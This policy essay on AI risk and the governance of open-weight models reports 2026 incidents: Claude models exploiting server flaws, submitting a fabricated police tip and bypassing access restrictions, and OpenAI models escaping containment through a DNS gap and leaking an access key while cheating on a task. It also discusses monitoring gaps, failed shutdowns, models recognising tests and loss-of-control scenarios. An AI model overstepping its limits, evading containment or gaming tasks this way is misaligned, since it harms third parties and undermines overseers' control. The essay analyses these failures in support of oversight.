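A large AI developer has specialists and software for this work, but it can still notice a fault late. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

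- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

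The false tip in that headline came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which included a form for witnesses. The page didn't describe the killer, but Claude wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted it.

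Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, and even a clear prohibition works only if the model follows it. A technical block on sending forms would have prevented the false tip however the model interpreted its instructions.

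Anthropic found the fake murder tip in its own test logs on 28 September and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. Anthropic had logged the tip but took 72 days to notice it, then another nine to notify the police. The police website's spam filter had caught the tip, so no detective wasted time on it.

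Another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to outside systems in January, went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic reviewed its own security tests after OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Fortune (2026). It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of individual test runs) and found three other cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found the January case.

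All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The error probably also delayed detection, since people who believe a test is sealed have little reason to look for damage outside it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute, day and night, would take a person more than 17 years, so a developer of this size has to use AI for much of its monitoring. But the reviewing model may miss the same things as the model it reviews. The furniture shop has an easier task because its employees can read a useful share of 400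 emails, though a small sample works only for common faults and would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in a million cases.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training to make the behaviour less likely.

### Stopping a system

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was trying to answer a research question in a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the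 run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI's monitoring was much faster here than Anthropic's had been with the false tip, but for most of those hours the company knew about the problem and had not stopped it. A shutdown procedure that nobody has tested under realistic conditions may fail when it's needed.

Besides stopping that run, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had confirmed its fixes and run more tests in which people try to break the containment. It abandoned further training of the model involved and planned a new run. When the company resumed work in October, it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI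 risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

An off switch is of little practical use, however good it is, if managers would never accept the losses from pausing the system. It also helps to decide in advance what must happen before a restart. Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents, and teams that had moved to other work had to meet security criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

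Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. TechSpot describes another internal OpenAI model that published a researcher's access key in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Someone who finds such a key can still use it after the model has stopped, so the company also has to cancel the key. Other people may also need a warning. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't learn of it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

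If a similar fault appeared in an open-weight model, every deployer would have to stop its own copy.

### One flaw in many products

A base model is one that other companies adapt or build into their products. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications rely on a few open base models, any flaw in those models spreads to the applications. Their examples include bias, vulnerability to attacks, and an ability to game monitoring after deployment.

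A flaw in a base model can pass through several companies before it reaches a user. One company might fine-tune the model for customer service, a second might compress it to run on cheaper chips, and a third might build the result into software that it sells to shops. Each starts from the weights it receives, so the flaw remains unless someone's changes happen to remove it. The shop may not know which base model its software contains.

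A fix has to pass through the same three companies. If each has a 70% chance of adopting it within a month and passing it on, only about 34% of the final products will have it by the end of the third month (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Closed models avoid this delay, but a bad update to one also reaches every customer at once.

Shared flaws also cause many failures at the same time. Suppose 1,000 shops each have an agent that fails on one day in 100. If the agents fail independently, about ten shops have trouble on a typical day, and their software suppliers can help them one by one. If all the failures come from the same flaw and the same trigger, there may be no failures for 99 days and then 1,000 in one day. The average number of failures per day is the same, but no supplier has enough staff to help that many shops at once. Failures can also spread from one agent to another, for example when a shop's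 agent forwards a malicious email to a delivery company's agent that has the same weakness.

Widespread use also has an advantage, because more people look for a popular model's flaws and can warn others. These warnings help only deployers who know they are using the model, so a company needs to track the models inside the software it buys as well as those it downloads.

Decentralised release makes it hard to track how far a model has spread, as Tse and colleagues note, so the number of products that could fail together is uncertain. Download counts also don't show whether the companies running a model keep logs, limit its permissions or have a way to stop it.

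### The dispute over loss of control

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, people could still stop the models once they noticed the problem. Loss of control would be a more serious failure, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Researchers disagree about whether publishing a model's weights makes loss of control more likely.

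*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that one company's defences would not prevent loss of control of open models run by others. It accepts that a company such as Anthropic might learn to keep its own powerful models under control. But open models would reach a similar level some months later, and a wide variety of people would run them, many with few or no defences against loss of control. The essay still calls open-source software one of humanity's most important public goods and does not support regulating open models today.

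The chance that someone loses control of a dangerous model depends on how many deployers run it as well as how careful each one is. If five laboratories each had a 1% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5%. If 1,000 deployers each had only a 0.1% chance, and their risks were independent, it would be about 63%. These percentages are invented for illustration. A model too weak to resist its operators would pose no such risk, however many people ran it.

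Tse and colleagues, by contrast, leave loss of control out of the risks their framework identifies for open release, because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Their framework still includes loss of control among the red lines it adopts from an earlier framework, so a developer could withhold a model on those grounds.

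Their statement may be accurate, but it gives little reassurance. Developers can't observe private copies, so even common problems there would be slow to come to light. Z.ai, a co-author, also has a commercial interest in the answer. The framework lists several factors that could plausibly contribute to a loss of control, including safety training that weakens by accident, fixes that deployers never install, and models that game monitoring.

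The known incidents of 2026 are also inconclusive. The models that escaped their restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic were closed, which fits the view that the danger is greatest where the most capable models first appear. But those companies could find the incidents because they had logs to search. The furniture shop would have no record if a model did something similar there.

Another objection to the essay is that the best closed models will be able to deal with whatever uncontrolled open models do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued this in an exchange that the essay quotes. He imagined a minor laboratory publishing the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, when "an army of superintelligences" would already be at work in the economy and the armed forces. These systems would probably discover a terrorist group that used the open model to build a weapon,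 and could limit the damage if they didn't. Kokotajlo added that he was not confident about this.

The essay replies that such a defence would require surveillance of open-model users worldwide. Few leaders in AI openly support that, and no country could impose it alone. The essay also argues that some dangers are arriving before the superintelligences that are supposed to contain them. The measured lag of open models in 2026 was a matter of months, shorter than the year or so or more that Kokotajlo assumed, which strengthens this reply. However, if AI research speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months could matter more than it does now.

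A more modest form of Kokotajlo's argument is that developers that keep good control of their models could use them to protect important systems and repair damage, even if other people's models were out of control. This doesn't require superintelligence or worldwide surveillance. Such defenses would help most against a model that is weaker than the defenders' and needs time to do harm, and much less if one brief failure could cause a catastrophe.

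### Evidence that could settle it

Besides counting incidents, researchers would need to know how many agents were running, for how long, and how closely anyone was watching them. Hosting companies could supply some of this information for open-weight models, and experiments could provide the rest.

| What to measure | Result that would support the essay | Result that would support Tse and colleagues |
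|---|---|---|
| The same model on the same tasks, with a typical deployer's controls and with a large developer's | It gets around restrictions more often, or for longer before anyone notices, with the deployer's controls | Little difference |
| Copies before and after ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuned copies resist correction more often | No consistent change |
| Ability to keep running after the operator tries to stop it | Open-weight models acquire this within months of closed ones | Open-weight models acquire it only after reliable defences are widespread |
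| Stronger, well-controlled models defending a simulated network against a weaker, uncontrolled one | The defenders often fail or respond too late | The defenders reliably contain it |

Comparing controls would test most directly whether release itself adds to the danger, because the model would be the same in both cases. To choose realistic controls, the researchers would first have to find out what deployers do in practice. They would also need to run the experiment in a sealed environment and check that nothing can get out, given what happened in Anthropic's tests.

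A result showing little difference would be harder to interpret than one showing a large difference. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well under both sets of controls because it recognised the experiment. Records from real deployments would help check this, if the deployers had kept them.

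## Rules and restrictions on release and access

Governments can require deployers to keep such records. They can also act earlier, when a developer buys chips or publishes a model, or later, by helping society withstand misuse. No rule covers everyone, and all national rules are weakened by the fact that anyone who publishes weights in one country makes them available in every other.

### Before training

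American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits how much computing power Chinese developers can own. These developers can still rent the same chips over the internet, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*. The committee, a panel of the US House of Representatives, describes a bill that would make it legally safer for cloud companies to report customers who threaten national security. Smugglers have also brought Nvidia chips into China without punishment, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

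Chip controls probably slow the developers they apply to, because copying published methods can't easily make up for having much less computing power. But the controls apply only to countries that the US government distrusts, so a careless developer in France or California can buy whatever chips it can afford.

Some laws also cover models based on the computing power used to train them. The European Union's strictest duties apply by default to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and the threshold in California's law is 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than half the European threshold.

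As algorithms improve, models with the same abilities can be trained with less computation and fall below these thresholds. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁶ calculations would take about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both thresholds. Legislators could keep lowering the thresholds, but the law would then cover more and more developers.

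### At release

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research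 or that require large companies to negotiate separately. Some recent Chinese licences require such negotiation, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. Models under those licences wouldn't qualify for the exemption, although anyone can download them.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if more than 10²⁵ calculations were used in training, and the Commission can designate a smaller model, for example because it has very many users. Whatever the model's licence, the developer must then test it for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

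Foreign developers must comply with the EU AI Act if they place a model on the EU market, and offering a free download counts. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though a company with no European business could probably ignore it. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, this would end the official download but leave existing copies running.

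People who alter a published model are mostly exempt from these duties. Under the guidelines, they take on a developer's obligations only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200, so someone who did that and uploaded the result would be far below the limit.

The other main laws on release work differently:

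| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, on much the same definition | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
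| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China | Control illegal content, and register services that could influence public opinion | In force since 15 August 2023 |

Neither of the American state laws exempts open-weight models. California counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so publishing weights triggers the duty to report. However, both laws rely mainly on disclosure, so a developer can comply by publishing a framework with lenient thresholds and following it. A small laboratory with a strong model avoids most of the duties, and a foreign laboratory with no assets in either state would be hard to fine.

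The Chinese measures apply to services, so they do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese standards committee discussed open models more directly in its advisory *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). The framework warns that flaws in open models spread to the products built on them and that criminals can adapt the models.

China's government has mostly encouraged open release. Its State Council wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. But the government has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models. Such a limit might slow the spread of open weights more than any Western law, because China has direct authority over the developers of most leading open-weight models.

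### American policy since 2024

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that the government collect evidence on risks, compare it with thresholds, and act if a model crossed them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open-weight models.

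The jump in models' hacking ability in spring 2026 led to closer review of closed models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

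Developers can volunteer such a model for government review for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of important systems can strengthen their defences early. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before a model's release.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

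The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release, and to work with other companies to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

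The legal basis of the letter is uncertain. The department relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and partly on a rule against exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the letter unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. An essay in the Harvard Law Review asks whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

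Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), points out that the June order's promise not to require licences doesn't mention export controls. The government could therefore use them again. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

Export controls are much less useful against open-weight models. The 2025 rule exempted them, and American export regulations generally don't cover technology that anyone can obtain freely. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5, the department probably could not have required a license for it. The letter therefore restricted a model whose developer could monitor its users, while anyone abroad could still download open-weight models, whose developers had no way to monitor users.

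The voluntary review has a similar gap. Sources told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that it doesn't include open models, though it might later. Forkast objects that the review would treat an open and a closed model with identical abilities differently, even though the open one is harder to correct after release. Only companies that might take part know the review's details, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

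Including open models would help if their developers took part. An American company might, but a Chinese company has little reason to show an unreleased model to the NSA. Testers can sometimes examine a model while it is available only online, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But neither institute could have stopped Moonshot AI from publishing the weights, however bad the results were.

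### Hosting sites and cloud services

Governments can also regulate the companies that store and run models. A hosting site can remove a dangerous model, and a cloud company can check its customers or refuse to offer a model that fails a test. Rules for these companies reach many users at once, including users of foreign models. For example, Airbnb says it runs the Chinese models it uses only through approved American providers, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A rule for those providers would therefore affect Airbnb.

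An article in Just Security proposes a common testing standard for all models, open or closed and American or foreign. NIST can publish such a standard but can't make it compulsory. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt it first, and the government would later write it into its contracts. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information became binding on defence contractors in this way. The article says that, on current evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing, but a Chinese developer could change that by improving its model.

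Existing law deals more with harmful content than with the models that produce it. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required websites to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't require anyone to remove the image models that people adapted to make them.

People can easily evade rules for hosting sites by copying models elsewhere. When Civitai banned models of real people, users moved thousands of them to other websites. A company or criminal with enough chips can run a private copy without a host. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible. Rules for hosts would still make a dangerous model harder to find and more expensive to run, which may be enough to stop unskilled users.

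### Rules for deployers

Most of the recent American proposals on Chinese models concern the organisations that use them. In July 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to ban government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Cotton argued that the models might contain backdoors and that audits provide only limited assurance.

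The Department of Homeland Security took a narrower step in October, banning DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the Select Committee on the CCP quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, who wants to extend the ban to all models from countries the US treats as adversaries. His bill to do so had not passed by then.

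On 20 November, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compare these models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American networks kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

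Their report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- create an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product
- set a standard for where models come from
- test Chinese models systematically
- support the development of American open-weight models

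For the last of these, the chairmen want American developers to get access to federal computing resources and government agencies to use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill with a similar aim, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

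The bill of materials would show companies which models are in the products they buy. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a company that buys Cursor may be using a Chinese model without knowing it. The list would also help that company find out when a newly discovered flaw affects it. But the list's accuracy depends on the supplier that writes it, and the supplier may have bought a renamed model without knowing its origin.

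A ban would protect government systems from a backdoor, if there is one, and make the country less dependent on Chinese suppliers. It would do very little to stop attackers from using Chinese models. The chairmen describe a break-in at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No rule for American contractors could have prevented that. Support for American open-weight models might speed up the spread of dangerous capabilities, unless the government also requires developers to hold back the most dangerous models.

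The Trump administration has so far preferred milder measures. According to the same Reuters report, officials have discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. This would discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The government might have to make a similar disclosure, since one of its websites used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

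### Society's defences

The last option is to protect potential targets. Executive Order 14409 also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. The order directs agencies to make defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. In biology, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

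Unlike most rules on release, these measures work no matter which model the attacker uses or where its developer is based. But they take effect slowly, because each hospital stays exposed until it installs the fix.

### Restriction or adaptation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), want to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. They compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and recommend that governments track high-end chips and help secure model weights, as governments do with the materials for such weapons. Seger and colleagues more cautiously recommend that developers delay the open release of some highly capable models until society is better prepared.

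Helen Toner argued against this approach in her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). When a model first acquires a dangerous skill, only a few rich companies can build one like it, so governments have few companies to control. The cost then falls, and more organisations can build a model with the same skill each year. To keep the skill contained, a government would have to supervise ever smaller companies and eventually individuals with ordinary computers. Toner doubts that this is feasible and worries about how intrusive it would become.

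Toner instead proposes using the delay between the first frontier model with a new skill and the cheaper models that people then know will follow. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which society can fix software, screen DNA orders or improve the detection of outbreaks. This depends on a workable defence that people can put in place before the buffer ends. Her argument concerns misuse, so it doesn't cover how to handle a model that its operators can't control.

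The buffer for hacking was roughly four to seven months in 2026, which is too short for many hospitals. Even a long buffer might not be enough for a biological weapon that has no good treatment.

Restriction and adaptation can also work together. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous hacking skill in January, an open-weight model matches it in June, and hospitals need until October to protect themselves. The hospitals are exposed to attacks using the open-weight model for four months. A rule that delays the model's release until October would close this gap. But if nobody uses that time to strengthen the hospitals' defenses, the rule only postpones the danger.

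Restrictions are much weaker when only one country imposes them. If the United States banned its developers from publishing powerful weights, Nvidia and Meta would have to obey, but Moonshot AI would not. American companies that wanted an open-weight model would have even more reason to choose a Chinese one. Controls on closed models can delay the spread of a capability while only one country has it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking within about five months. The American restrictions on foreign access lasted less than three weeks, and even if they had stayed in place, they could not have kept that level of ability from foreigners for much longer than those five months.

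Adaptation works better across borders because a repaired program resists attacks from any country's models. It still depends on foreign developers, because defenders have time to adapt only if the first model with a dangerous skill stays closed for a while. Any developer that publishes weights at the frontier would end that buffer. Moonshot AI's stated policy of staying behind closed models that have been public for at least three months would preserve a short buffer, but no law requires it. Defenders abroad also need access to the leading closed models, which they lost under the June letter.

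Adaptation is therefore easier to justify for software flaws, and restriction for biology. But restrictions would not work for long unless they also covered Chinese developers.

### Calls for an agreed slowdown

An agreement between countries would avoid the problem that national rules apply only within a country's borders. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

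Amodei's more detailed proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is for American law. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

If the leading developers alone slowed down, less cautious ones could catch up. A leader with a five-month advantage that waited 90 days would have about two months left if its rivals kept their pace, though they might slow down too, since they learn partly from the leaders' models. A shorter lead would also shorten the adaptation buffer for the next dangerous skill. A slowdown among American companies alone could therefore leave defenders with less time, unless the companies used the wait to help them prepare.

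David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing established companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competition. The charge is plausible because compliance costs take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. If the required tests cost $5 million, they would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one.

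The danger may be real despite the companies' commercial interest, and Amodei's rules would also bind Anthropic. How much the rules would protect established companies depends on whom they cover. A law limited to the most expensive training runs would exempt most small developers. A law that in practice required developers to keep control of their weights would shut out open-weight models, the closed companies' cheapest competitors.
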